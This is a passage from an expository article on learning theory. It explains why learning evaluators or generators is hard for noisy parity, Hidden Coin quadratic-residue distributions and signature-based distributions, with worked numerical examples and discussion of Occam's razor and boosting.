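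Kearns and colleagues show that a very simple machine, a probabilistic finite automaton, can produce this distribution. The automaton is a set of states, each with one arrow labeled 0 and one labeled 1, and each arrow has a probability. It starts in a fixed state and follows arrows at random according to their probabilities, writing the label of each arrow it follows. The automaton for noisy parity has two parallel tracks of $n$ states each. It is on track 0 when the bits of $S$ written so far have an even sum, and on track 1 when the sum is odd. Each of the first $n-1$ bits is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Writing a 1 at a position in $S$ moves the automaton to the other track, and any other bit leaves it on the same track. The last bit is the track's number with probability $1-\eta$ and the opposite bit with probability $\eta$.

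For example, with $n=4$ and $S=\{1,3\}$, an automaton that writes 110 switches to track 1 at the first bit and stays there. If $\eta=0.1$, it then writes a 1 with probability 0.9, so the string 1101 has probability $0.9/8=0.1125$ and 1100 has probability $0.1/8=0.0125$.

The automaton is a tiny next-token model. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) shows that a simple recurrent language model with a two-dimensional hidden state can also produce any noisy parity distribution exactly.

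### How an evaluator gives away the secret

A learner with a good evaluator $\hat D$ for the noisy distribution can use it to predict the parity for any beginning $x$. It evaluates $\hat D$ on $x0$ and $x1$ and predicts the last bit of the string with the higher probability.

To see how good the evaluator has to be, consider a beginning $x$ for which it prefers the wrong last bit. Given $x$, it assigns the right bit a probability of at most 1/2, while the target assigns it $1-\eta$. The KL divergence on that last bit is then at least $1-H(\eta)$, where

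$$H(\eta)=-\eta\log_2\eta-(1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta)$$

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\eta$. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence on whole strings is at least the fraction of such beginnings times $1-H(\eta)$. So an evaluator with divergence at most $\varepsilon(1-H(\eta))$ predicts the parity correctly for all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of beginnings. For $\eta=0.1$, $H(\eta)$ is about 0.469, so an evaluator with a divergence of at most 0.053 bits is wrong for at most 10% of beginnings.

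That is enough to recover $S$ itself. To test whether position 5 is in $S$, we take a random $x$, flip its fifth bit and see whether the predicted parity changes. Both predictions are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over a few hundred random choices of $x$ settles the matter almost certainly. Doing this for every position gives $S$, and with it a nearly perfect evaluator. (The learner can estimate $\eta$ by checking the sum against fresh samples.)

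A threshold of 0.053 bits is less demanding than it may sound, because the trivial hypothesis that all $n$-bit strings are equally likely has a divergence of only 0.531 bits, whatever $n$ is. That half bit is all there is to learn about the distribution. For 1,000-bit strings, it comes to about 0.0005 bits per position, so the training loss averaged over positions would hardly show whether a model had found the secret.

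Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022), in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, prove a version of this argument for total variation distance. Their version also covers functions with up to about $\log n$ output bits. They turn an evaluator at distance $\varepsilon$ into a predictor with error at most $2(\eta+\varepsilon)$. For $\eta=0.1$, this bound is at least 20%, however good the evaluator is. For a single noisy bit, a direct calculation gives a better bound. Each beginning for which the evaluator gives the wrong bit the higher probability adds at least $(1-2\eta)/2$ times that beginning's probability to the distance, so the error is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-2\eta)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 12.5%.

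Efficiently learning an evaluator is therefore at least as hard as finding $S$ from noisy samples. Kearns and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can learn probabilistic finite automata with an evaluator if the noisy parity assumption holds for some constant noise rate below 1/2.

### How hard noisy parity is

Gaussian elimination fails on noisy samples because adding equations together also adds their errors. If each of $k$ equations is wrong independently with probability $\eta$, their sum is wrong with probability

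$$\frac{1-(1-2\eta)^k}{2}$$

For $\eta=0.1$, this is 18% for two equations, 45% for ten, and within a hundred-thousandth of 1/2 for 50. Solving for 100 unknown bits typically means adding about 50 equations.

Another approach is to pick a small batch of samples, hope they are all clean, solve the equations and check the answer against fresh samples. With 100 unknown bits and $\eta=0.1$, a batch of 100 samples is clean about once in 38,000 tries, so a laptop could find the secret. With 1,000 unknown bits, a batch of 1,000 is clean about once in $6\times10^{45}$ tries. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that the best algorithms of this kind take time $2^{O(\eta n)}$.

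The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is faster for long secrets with constant noise. It collects a very large number of samples and adds pairs that agree on a block of bits, which cancels that block. Each round cancels many bits, so the algorithm needs few rounds and the noise stays below 1/2 by a usable margin. It takes about $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time and as many samples. A variant by Lyubashevsky needs only about $n^{1+c}$ samples, for a small constant $c$, but takes $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$ time. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes these two algorithms as the state of the art and notes that researchers often assume their running times are the best possible.

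The problem becomes easy only when the noise is very low. At a rate of about $(\log n)/n$, a batch of $n$ samples is noise-free with probability about $1/n$, so guessing which batch is noise-free takes polynomial time. But *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known even at a rate of about $(\log n)^2/n$, which is far below 10% for long secrets.

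Most of the support for the assumption comes from the long failure to find a faster algorithm. Cryptographers would also like a proof that random instances are as hard as the worst cases of some established problem. They have such proofs for learning with errors, a related problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, but *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) describes the corresponding results for noisy parity as weaker.

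Aggarwal and colleagues recently improved on them using linear codes, which are sets of strings defined by linear equations modulo 2. They show that an efficient algorithm for noisy parity at a noise rate of $n^{-\alpha}$, for a constant $\alpha$ below 1, would solve one of two problems for every linear code. The first is correcting random errors in the code, and the second is distinguishing noisy strings of a companion code, called its dual, from random strings. Anyone can add noise to cleaner samples, so hardness at this rate would carry over to constant rates such as 0.1. The result's weak point is its assumption that both problems are hard at the same time. Aggarwal and colleagues call this assumption non-standard and know of no independent study of it.

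All of this holds only if the learner cannot choose the beginnings. A learner with conditional sampling can find $S$ almost at once by choosing beginnings that contain a single 1. The last bit is then usually 1 if that 1 is at a position in $S$, and usually 0 otherwise. With 99 positions and 10% noise, sampling 21 continuations of each beginning (about 2,100 in all) identifies $S$ with less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of error. With probability access, one query per position is enough. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) explains that a quantum computer can also solve the problem easily if it receives all the examples at once in a quantum superposition. With ordinary samples, however, noisy parity is widely thought to be hard for quantum computers too.

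### Why the proof doesn't reach generators

A generator for noisy parity returns a random beginning and a last bit that is right 90% of the time, which is exactly what the learner was already receiving. To get the parity for one particular 99-bit beginning, we would have to run the generator about $2^{99}$ times to see that beginning once. So we can't practically compare $x0$ with $x1$ as we could with an evaluator, and the proof that an evaluator reveals $S$ doesn't apply to generators.

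In principle, a good generator determines the secret $S$. With $\eta=0.1$, the noisy parity distributions for any two different secrets are at total variation distance 0.4, so a generator less than 0.2 from the target is more than 0.2 from every other secret's distribution. But extracting $S$ from the generator might take exponential time.

But it is hard to see how a learner would build such a generator without finding $S$. Without noise, a generator could store some samples and add up random subsets of them without finding $S$, because the sum of any two samples is another valid sample. With noise, each addition makes the last bit less reliable. Replaying single samples keeps the noise at 10% but produces no new strings. For 1,000-bit beginnings and a million stored samples, a generator would have to add at least 66 samples at a time to reach most of the possible beginnings. The last bit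 would then be right only about 50.00002% of the time.

The hardness result for evaluators also rules out many kinds of generator. A generator that writes a string from left to right and exposes its next-bit probabilities is also an evaluator, because those probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole string. The same holds if it writes the bits in a different order.

Learning can still be hard when the predictor gives only samples, not probabilities, if the user can choose the beginning. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* proves a hardness result, also under the noisy parity assumption, for predictors that only have to sample a last bit for a given $x$. In our example, an accurate predictor samples the right last bit 90% of the time for a typical $x$, and repeated draws make the answer clearer.

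A learned generator could avoid these results only if it were hard to run backwards, much like a one-way function. Otherwise, someone could take a beginning $x$ and efficiently pick, at random, one of the settings of the generator's random bits that lead to it. Running the generator on that setting would give a last bit for $x$, and so the parity. This requirement doesn't rule out such a generator, because the noisy parity assumption itself implies that one-way functions exist.

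### The generator question since 1994

Kearns and colleagues left open whether probabilistic finite automata are efficiently learnable with a generator. They used pseudorandom functions to prove that learning with a generator is hard, but only for the much larger class of all distributions with polynomial-size circuits.

The same gap exists in research on quantum circuits. Hinsche and colleagues show that adding a single T-gate, a non-Clifford gate, lets a circuit produce noisy parity with $\eta=\sin^2(\pi/8)$, about 14.6%. Under the noisy parity assumption, no efficient algorithm can then learn the circuits' output distributions with an evaluator. One T-gate makes a circuit only slightly harder to simulate, and ordinary computers can simulate circuits with about $\log n$ of them, so distributions that are easy to simulate can still be hard to learn. This proof also covers only evaluators.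 Hinsche and colleagues do prove a result for generators, but it is for general quantum circuits and again needs pseudorandom functions.

*Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* finds noisy parity in the measured outputs of systems of quantum particles that don't interact. It likewise proves that learning an evaluator is hard, and notes that an efficient generator learner remains possible. However, under the noisy parity assumption, such a learner couldn't work by finding a free-fermion state that matches the samples, because the state's outcome probabilities are easy to compute, so it would serve as an evaluator. *Complexity phase transitions in instantaneous quantum polynomial-time circuits* (2022) uses noisy parity in the same way for another family of quantum circuits, under a slightly modified assumption.

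Pirnay and colleagues tabulate what follows when a class of functions is hard to learn from random examples. If the functions have one output bit, learning an evaluator for the corresponding distributions is hard, but learning a generator is "not necessarily hard". This rules out the simplest general theorem that would settle the matter, one that turns hard functions into hard-to-generate distributions. A proof that learning a generator for noisy parity is hard would therefore have to use something specific to parity.

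Nobody seems to have published an efficient algorithm that learns a generator for noisy parity, or a proof, under the usual assumption, that none exists. A proof of hardness would also answer the question about finite automata, since they include noisy parity, but an algorithm wouldn't, because other automata might still be hard to learn.

In the statistical query model, a learner can't look at individual samples. It chooses a function and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within a set tolerance. *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* gives a lower bound on the order of $2^{n/3}$ queries for learning even noiseless parity distributions in this model, even when the tolerance is as fine as about $2^{-n/3}$. The bound needs no unproved assumption, and it holds for generators as well as evaluators because it concerns how much information the answers contain. It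 extends to noisy parity because each average over noisy samples equals the average of a slightly different function over clean ones.

Common training methods are mostly of this kind, because they adjust a model using averages over many examples. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that gradient descent can't learn parities in polynomially many steps, even though neural networks of linear size can represent every parity. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit by treating each sample as an exact equation. An efficient method for learning a noisy parity generator would also have to use individual samples, but it couldn't rely on any one of them being correct.

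## Hidden coin flips: a generator that works by keeping its samples

Nobody knows whether an efficient learner can find a generator for noisy parity. Kearns and colleagues end their paper with a class of distributions for which they can answer that question, called *Hidden Coin*. These distributions have small evaluators, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient learner can find them. A very simple learner does find a good generator, which, oddly, contains the learner's entire sample.

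### Squares and disguised non-squares

A Hidden Coin distribution is defined by two large primes $p$ and $q$, a probability $r$ and a number $z$. All arithmetic is modulo $N=pq$, so only the remainder after division by $N$ counts. The number $z$ isn't the square of anything modulo $N$. To produce an output, the generator picks a random $x$ that shares no factor with $N$ and flips a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. It outputs $x^2$ on heads and $zx^2$ on tails. Since $zx^2$ isn't a square either, whether an output is a square shows how the coin landed. The generator includes $N$ with each output, but not the factors of $N$.

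Let $N=21$ and $z=5$. Twelve positive numbers below 21 share no factor with it except 1. Their squares leave three different remainders when divided by 21, namely 1, 4 and 16, and each remainder comes from four of the twelve numbers. Multiplying these remainders by 5 and dividing by 21 again leaves 5, 20 and 17. If $r=0.7$, each of 1, 4 and 16 has probability $0.7/3\approx0.233$, and each of 5, 17 and 20 has probability 0.1.

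Anyone who knows the factors can read the coin flips, because a number is a square modulo $N$ exactly when it is a square modulo both primes. Modulo 3 the only square is 1, and modulo 7 the squares are 1, 2 and 4. This sorts the twelve numbers into four types:

| Numbers | Square modulo 3? | Square modulo 7? | Jacobi symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16 | yes | yes | +1 |
| 5, 17, 20 | no | no | +1 |
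| 2, 8, 11 | no | yes | −1 |
| 10, 13, 19 | yes | no | −1 |

The test is fast even for large primes. The number $y$ is a square modulo $p$ exactly when $y^{(p-1)/2}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. A small evaluator with $p$, $q$, $r$ and $z$ built in can therefore find the type of $y$ and return either $r$ or $1-r$, in both cases divided by $(p-1)(q-1)/4$, the number of members of each type.

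The last column of the table shows why the choice of $z$ matters. The Jacobi symbol of $y$ is the product of two signs, one for each prime factor of $N$. Each sign is +1 if $y$ is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it isn't. A method much like Euclid's algorithm computes this product from $y$ and $N$ without using the primes. If $z$ were 2, heads would give 1, 4 or 16, with Jacobi symbol +1, and tails would give 2, 8 or 11, with Jacobi symbol −1. A learner could then see each coin flip and estimate $r$ by counting the heads. With $z=5$, the two minus signs cancel, so tails have Jacobi symbol +1 as well.

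Kearns and colleagues allow any non-square $z$, and two thirds of the non-squares fail this test. Their theorem still holds because a learner must succeed on every distribution in the class, including those whose $z$ passes the test.

The *quadratic residuosity assumption* is that, when $p$ and $q$ are large and secret, no efficient algorithm can distinguish squares from non-squares with Jacobi symbol +1. Anyone who could factor $N$ could distinguish them, but nobody has published an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could factor them, so this assumption, unlike noisy parity, gives no protection against quantum learners. Goldwasser and Micali had already used the same idea for encryption, with a random square standing for 0 and a disguised non-square for 1, so a Hidden Coin sample is in effect a list of encrypted coin flips.

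### Fresh samples from stored ones

The learner in Theorem 18 of the paper draws a large sample and keeps it. To produce a new output, its generator picks one of the stored numbers at random, multiplies it by the square of a fresh random $x$, and returns the product along with $N$.

Multiplying by a square never changes a number's type. If the stored number is 17, multiplying it by 1, 4 or 16, chosen uniformly at random, gives 17, 5 or 20, each with probability 1/3. One stored tail is therefore enough to sample uniformly from all tails, and the same is true for heads. The learner doesn't need to find out whether a stored number is a head or a tail.

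The outputs are also new. If $N$ has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, there are more than $10^{600}$ numbers of each type, so the generator will practically never repeat a stored one.

With noisy parity, the obvious way to make new samples was to add up old ones, but each addition made the last bit less reliable. The Hidden Coin learner can make new samples from stored ones without adding noise. It multiplies a stored sample by a square, which it gets by squaring a number of its choice.

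The only error is in the proportion of heads. If a fraction $\hat r$ of the $m$ stored numbers are squares, the generator outputs squares with probability exactly $\hat r$ instead of $r$, and its total variation distance from the target is $|r-\hat r|$. The typical size of this gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}$$

For $r=0.5$, the typical gap between $\hat r$ and $r$ is 0.05 with 100 samples, 0.005 with 10,000 and 0.0005 with a million. Kearns and colleagues use on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which brings $\hat r$ within $\varepsilon$ of $r$. KL divergence falls faster because it shrinks with the square of the gap. With $m$ samples, it averages about $0.72/m$ bits, or 0.00007 bits for 10,000 samples.

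That average doesn't apply when $r$ is very close to 0 or 1, because the sample may contain no heads or no tails, which makes the divergence infinite. The repair from the first section also works here. With some small probability, the generator outputs a random number that shares no factor with $N$.

Kearns and colleagues note that many standard statistical methods also store the whole sample. One of them, kernel density estimation, generates in a similar way, by picking a stored point and moving it a small random distance. But a kernel density estimate is also an evaluator, because it gives the density at a point $y$ by adding up a contribution from each stored point according to its distance from $y$. The corresponding sum for Hidden Coin would count the stored numbers of the same type as $y$, but nobody can tell which ones those are without the factors.

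### What an evaluator would reveal

Kearns and colleagues call the proof that evaluators are hard to learn "straightforward" and leave it out. The proof can follow a related one in Xiao's *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (2010).

Suppose an efficient algorithm did learn evaluators for Hidden Coin. Someone has a number $y$ and a modulus $N$ with unknown factors, and wants to know whether $y$ is a square. If the Jacobi symbol is −1, it isn't. If the symbol is +1, they can use the learner as follows:

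1. Make training data with $r=0.9$. Heads are easy, since anyone can square a random number. Tails need a disguised non-square, and Xiao uses the fact that −1 is one whenever both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. (Modulo 21, −1 is the same as 20, which is in the second row of the table.) So each training example is $x^2$ with probability 0.9 and $-x^2$ with probability 0.1.
2. Run the learner on these examples to get an evaluator.
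3. Exactly one of $y$ and $-y$ is a square. Multiply both by the same random square, ask the evaluator for the probabilities of the two results, and guess that the more probable one is the square.
4. Repeat step 3 with 21 different random squares and take the majority answer.

In each such pair, the target makes the square nine times as likely as the non-square, which is the same ratio as between the right and wrong last bits in noisy parity at 10% noise. By the same calculation, an evaluator with a divergence of at most 0.053 bits is wrong on at most 10% of pairs.

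The random square in step 3 replaces the pair with a uniformly random one, so each guess is right with probability at least 90%, even if $y$ is in the bad 10%. The majority of 21 guesses is wrong with probability less than 1 in 500,000. An efficient evaluator learner would therefore break the quadratic residuosity assumption for these moduli.

The argument works only if $r$ is well away from one half. At $r=0.5$ with a disguised $z$, the target is uniform over the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1, and an almost perfect evaluator returns about $2/N$ for each of them. An evaluator that ignores the types has an error of 0.531 bits at $r=0.9$ but only 0.0003 bits at $r=0.51$, where it could therefore be very accurate without any information about squares. The theorem requires only some of the distributions to be hard. An autoregressive model can't learn those either, since it is also an evaluator.

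### A short generator that the learner can't write

Anyone who knows $r$ and $z$ can write a much shorter generator that flips the coin and outputs $x^2$ or $zx^2$. For a 2,048-bit $N$, storing $N$, $z$ and three decimal places of $r$ takes about half a kilobyte, while 10,000 stored outputs take about 2.6 megabytes. Making $r$ ten times more precise adds three or four bits to the short generator, but the learner would need a hundred times as many samples, or about 256 megabytes, to match that precision.

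The learner can't find $r$ by trying $r=0.01$, $r=0.02$ and so on, and keeping the value that fits the sample best. Even with a suitable $z$, checking the fit would mean telling mostly squares from mostly non-squares, which the assumption rules out.

In a related example from Xiao's paper, the learner receives numbers labeled by whether they are squares modulo $N$, mixed with examples that reveal the digits of $N$. Predicting the label of a given number is hard, under the same assumption for the same kind of modulus. But once the learner has recovered $N$, it can discard the original sample and generate its own labeled examples from random squares and their negatives. The proportion of squares is almost exactly the same for every target, so there is no hidden $r$ to copy. The Hidden Coin learner keeps its samples mainly because they have the right proportion of heads, which it can't determine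 even though it can reproduce it.

### Occam's razor and its converse

This matters for the general question of whether a successful learner must be able to compress its data. Researchers usually study this question in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where the learner sees examples labeled by an unknown rule and outputs its own rule for predicting new labels.

In PAC learning, compression is enough for learning. Suppose an algorithm always finds a rule of at most 1,000 bits that fits all of 70,000 random examples. A given rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time fits them all with probability at most $0.99^{70{,}000}$. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ rules of that length, so the chance that any rule this inaccurate fits all the examples is below 1 in 10,000. Blumer and three co-authors called this result Occam's razor, and *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational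 Complexity* (2011) presents the argument as a partial mathematical justification of the philosophical principle. Kearns and colleagues say that the result also holds for learning distributions.

The converse would be that anything efficiently learnable is also efficiently compressible. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved a strong form of it for PAC learning. The method runs a learner three times: on ordinary examples, on examples chosen so that the first rule is right only half the time, and on examples where the first two rules disagree. The new rule is a majority vote of the three. If each rule has error $a$ on its own examples, the vote has error at most

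$$3a^2-2a^3$$

Starting from 10%, this gives 2.8%, then 0.23%, then 0.0016%, and a fourth round brings it below one in a billion. Each round triples the number of rules, so the final vote uses 81.

Suppose the original learner memorises its sample and needs 1,000 examples for 10% error. The 81 rules together store 81,000 examples. If the learner aimed directly for an error of one in a billion, and its sample grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, it would have to store 100 billion. In general, Schapire shows that the size of the hypothesis never needs to grow faster than a polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Board and Pitt, in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, prove a different partial converse that covers many natural classes of rules.

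Some prediction tasks require an accurate learner to retain much of its sample. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (2022) describes a 2021 result by Brown and colleagues that any highly accurate classifier for such a task keeps an amount of information about its training data proportional to the size of the whole dataset. But that result uses a distribution tailored to the sample size, so it doesn't contradict Schapire's theorem, which is about how a hypothesis for one fixed class grows as the allowed error shrinks.

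Schapire's method, called boosting, doesn't carry over to generators. It uses labels to find where a rule is wrong, so that the next run can concentrate on those cases. A Hidden Coin generator's errors are in the proportions of its outputs, not in any single output, and there is no meaningful way to take a majority vote of three generators' outputs. Xiao notes that no equivalent of boosting is known for learning generators.

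With unlimited computing time the problem would disappear, because the learner could factor $N$, count the squares and write the short generator. *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) proves that, when computing time is unlimited, learning and compression are equivalent for sorting examples into several categories. For any learnable problem of that kind, a sample can be compressed to roughly the logarithm of its original size.

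### Conjecture 19 and Naor's result

Kearns and colleagues conjecture that, under the quadratic residuosity assumption, there is a constant $\alpha>0$ such that the size of any efficiently learned Hidden Coin generator must grow at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{\alpha}$ (Conjecture 19). This doesn't rule out a generator smaller than one that stores all its samples. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, reducing the error by a factor of a million would require a hypothesis about a thousand times larger, whereas $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ would increase by only about 20.

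The conjecture doesn't follow from the hardness of evaluators, because a learner might compress its sample without finding out $r$. Some newer encryption schemes allow any computation on encrypted bits. If the coin flips were encrypted that way, the learner could count the heads in encrypted form, store the few encrypted digits of the total, and use them to generate new encrypted flips with the right bias. With Hidden Coin, multiplying two outputs adds their hidden bits modulo 2 (for instance, $5\cdot17=85$, which is 1 modulo 21, so two tails make a head). Counting also requires multiplying hidden bits, and no one knows how to do that so that the result is an ordinary Hidden Coin output. A proof of the conjecture would have to rule out every such way of compressing the sample.

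Two years later, Naor showed that the converse of Occam's razor fails for some distributions, in the same paper that uses digital signatures to make generators harder to learn than evaluators. A learner can approximate these distributions to within any $\varepsilon$, but its hypothesis must have size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. (The abstract has "proportional to epsilon", evidently a slip.) This applies to evaluators as well as generators, so even learners that can do more than reproduce samples may need a large hypothesis. Conjecture 19 still seems to be open for Hidden Coin itself.

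## Signed messages: easy to check, hard to produce

In every example so far where one kind of learning was easier than the other, the generator was easier to learn. The opposite is true of the distributions that Naor constructed in 1996, for which learning even an approximate generator is infeasible. As Tewari describes the construction, anyone can compute an outcome's probability from public information, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function, which seems intractable without a secret key. Digital signatures give a concrete distribution with both properties.

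### How signatures work

A digital signature is a string that shows who sent a message. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The second computes a signature from a message and the secret key. The third, the verifier, takes a message, a signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects.

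In a small example of textbook RSA, the public key is the modulus 33 and the exponent 3, and the secret key is the exponent 7. The signature on a message $m$ is the remainder of $m^7$ on division by 33. The verifier cubes the signature and checks that the remainder is $m$. For example, the signature on 5 is 14, and $14^3=2744=83\cdot33+5$. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the secret exponent, so real keys use a modulus too large to factor.

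Textbook RSA has a flaw, though. We can pick the signature first and cube it to find the message it signs. The cube of 4 is 64, which leaves remainder 31, so 4 is a valid signature on 31. Cubing random signatures gives a perfect generator of random signed messages, without the secret key. We can also multiply two signed messages to get a third. The signatures on 5 and 7 are 14 and 28, and their product leaves remainder 29, which is the signature on 2, the remainder of $5\cdot7$. The Hidden Coin learner made new samples in much the same way.

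Practical schemes block both tricks by hashing the message with a public function and signing the hash. Someone who starts from a signature must then find a message with a particular hash, and the hash of a product isn't the product of the hashes.

### What counts as a forgery

Kalavasis and colleagues use a definition called security against random message attacks. A forger receives the public key and valid signatures on $N$ random messages, where $N$ can be any polynomial in the key length. The forger wins by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. In a secure scheme, every efficient forger's chance of winning shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Cryptographers usually require security even when the forger chooses which messages the signer signs.

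The construction also needs *unique* signatures, meaning that each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. In *Unique Signatures and Verifiable Random Functions from the DH-DDH Separation*, Lysyanskaya credits the idea to Goldwasser and Ostrovsky. The only earlier unique signature scheme that didn't rely on an idealised hash function was based on the RSA assumption that no efficient algorithm can undo raising a random number to the public exponent. Lysyanskaya's scheme uses groups in which the answer to a certain problem is easy to check but apparently hard to find.

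### An evaluator from a single sample

Each sample from our distribution consists of the public key, a uniformly random message of $\ell$ bits, and the signature on that message. The learner only needs to copy the public key from the first sample. Its evaluator returns $2^{-\ell}$ if a string starts with that key and the verifier accepts the rest, and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are exact because each message has only one valid signature, so there are $2^\ell$ valid pairs of message and signature, all equally likely. If a message could have several valid signatures, the verifier would still accept the valid pairs, but it might not be enough to determine how the message's probability is divided among its signatures.

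There is also a small generator, namely the signing algorithm with the secret key built in. To see why an efficient learner can't find a good one, suppose that some learner, with probability at least 2/3, outputs a sampler within total variation distance 1/4 of the target. A forger can give this learner $N$ signed messages and run the resulting sampler once. Under the target, the message is new with probability at least $1-N/2^\ell$, so a good sampler produces a new signed message with probability at least $3/4-N/2^\ell$. The forger therefore wins with probability at least

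$$\frac23\left(\frac34-\frac{N}{2^\ell}\right)=\frac12-\frac{2N}{3\cdot2^\ell}$$

For 128-bit messages and a billion samples, the last term is about $2\times10^{-30}$, so the forger succeeds practically half the time.

Much worse generators would also break the scheme. A sampler at distance 0.99 from the target still produces a new signed message about once in 100 draws, and the forger can use the verifier to find it. A generator with a KL divergence of 10 bits from the target would produce one at least about once in 1,024 draws. A hypothesis that attaches 2,048 random bits to each message in place of a signature has a divergence of 2,048 bits, and no efficient learner can reliably reduce that even to 10 bits.

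Storing the samples was enough for Hidden Coin, but it doesn't work here when messages are long. A generator that replays stored pairs is within distance 1/4 only if it has stored three quarters of all possible messages, which takes about $1.39\cdot2^\ell$ samples. A learner could manage the 1.5 million samples needed for 20-bit messages, but 128-bit messages need about $5\times10^{38}$. Rejection sampling with the evaluator doesn't help either, because a random 2,048-bit string is the right signature with probability $2^{-2048}$.

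Unlike with noisy parity, better access doesn't help the learner here. Conditional sampling lets the learner choose a message and receive its signature, and next-bit probabilities let it read the signature off one bit at a time. Both amount to having chosen messages signed. If the scheme meets the usual stricter standard, which requires it to withstand such requests, the learner still can't sign anything new once the access ends.

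The evaluator also can't predict the next bit. After the public key and a message, the next bit is the first bit of the signature, and finding it is part of signing the message. So no efficient learner can find a good autoregressive model of these strings.

### Random solutions of an unknown formula

Signatures also make it hard to learn to sample from some sets that look much more ordinary. In *Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012), a learner receives random solutions of an unknown logical condition from a known class and must learn to sample from the full set of solutions. Kalavasis and colleagues later posed the same task for languages. The obvious plan is to reconstruct the condition and then sample from its solutions, but either step may be hard.

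Their Theorem 60 turns secure signature schemes into hardness results for any class of conditions that can encode circuits with their solutions intact. One such class is 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of requirements that each join up to three variables or negated variables with "or". The proof converts a learner for the class into a forger:

1. Fix a public key. The verifier is now a circuit whose solutions are the valid signed messages.
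2. Rewrite the circuit as a 3-CNF formula by giving each gate its own variable and adding clauses that force the correct value. For a gate $g$ that computes "$a$ and $b$", the clauses are "not $g$, or $a$", "not $g$, or $b$" and "$g$, or not $a$, or not $b$". The message and signature determine every gate's value, so each signed message corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula.
3. Translate the signed messages that the forger received into solutions. With a unique scheme, these are uniformly random solutions of the formula, which is what the learner expects.
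4. Run the learner, draw a solution from its sampler, and translate the solution back into a message and a signature. If the sampler is good, the message is almost certainly new.

The theorem also covers very weak learners. Suppose a learner succeeds only 1% of the time, and even then its sampler is at distance 0.99. The theorem rules it out if every forger with enough time to run the conversion wins with probability below 1 in 40,000. The signatures don't have to be perfectly unique. It is enough that, for nearly all keys, the signer could have produced almost every pair the verifier accepts, and signing random messages gives a nearly uniform choice among those pairs.

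De and colleagues apply the theorem to known signature schemes. One assumption they use is the strong RSA assumption, under which the attacker may also choose the exponent. They conclude that no algorithm can learn to sample the solutions of 3-CNF formulas, even in subexponential time.

The learner can reconstruct these formulas closely from samples. It starts with every possible clause and deletes those that some sample violates. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 clauses on three different variables, and the first sample eliminates an eighth of them. The learner never deletes a clause of the original formula, so every solution of the reconstructed formula also solves the original. About 90 million samples are enough to ensure, almost certainly, that the reconstructed formula keeps at least 99% of the original solutions. The learner then has a nearly perfect description of the solutions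 and can check any candidate against it, but may still be unable to produce a new solution.

Finding even one solution of a 3-CNF formula is hard in the worst case. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani had shown that a procedure for solving any search problem with quickly checkable answers would be enough to sample solutions almost uniformly. De and colleagues present their result as evidence that a supply of random solutions does not make up for the lack of such a procedure.

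The result extends to monotone 2-CNF formulas, which are used in the hard counting problem for OR circuits. Their all-true solution doesn't correspond to any signed message, so a one-to-one translation is impossible. De and colleagues instead use a "blow-up" construction, similar to those in proofs that approximate counting is hard. It enlarges the formula so that solutions encoding signed messages greatly outnumber the others.

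### Conditions that can be learned

De and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for some classes. A *halfspace* is a weighted vote, in which a string is a solution if the total weight of its 1s reaches a threshold. One of their algorithms learns to sample the solutions of an unknown halfspace in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The problem becomes hard when the strings must satisfy two halfspaces at once, because the signature argument then applies.

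Even for one halfspace, solutions may be extremely rare. If only one string in $2^{50}$ is a solution, the rule "nothing is a solution" is almost always right, but it gives no way to sample solutions. This is why learning to sample can be much harder than learning to classify random strings. To deal with this, De and colleagues first use an algorithm they call a densifier to find a larger set that contains nearly all the solutions and in which solutions are reasonably common. The learner can then sample from this set, learn to recognise solutions within it, and discard the samples that aren't solutions.

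Their other main example is DNF formulas, which list alternatives such as "$a$ and not $b$, or $c$ and $d$". With 1,024 variables, the densifier draws 20 solutions at a time and writes down every variable on which all 20 agree. If all 20 satisfy the same alternative, that list is very likely to be the alternative, because the chance that any variable it doesn't mention also agrees in all 20 is below 0.2%. All 20 satisfy a given alternative about once in a million batches if half of all solutions satisfy it, and about once in $10^{18}$ if an eighth do. The running time for a formula with $s$ alternatives is $n^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than $2^n$.

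Once the learner has the alternatives, it can sample easily by picking an alternative with the right probability, filling in the remaining variables at random, and correcting for solutions that satisfy several alternatives. With 3-CNF formulas, the learner can complete the first step of the plan but not the second.

### When the description is easy to sample from

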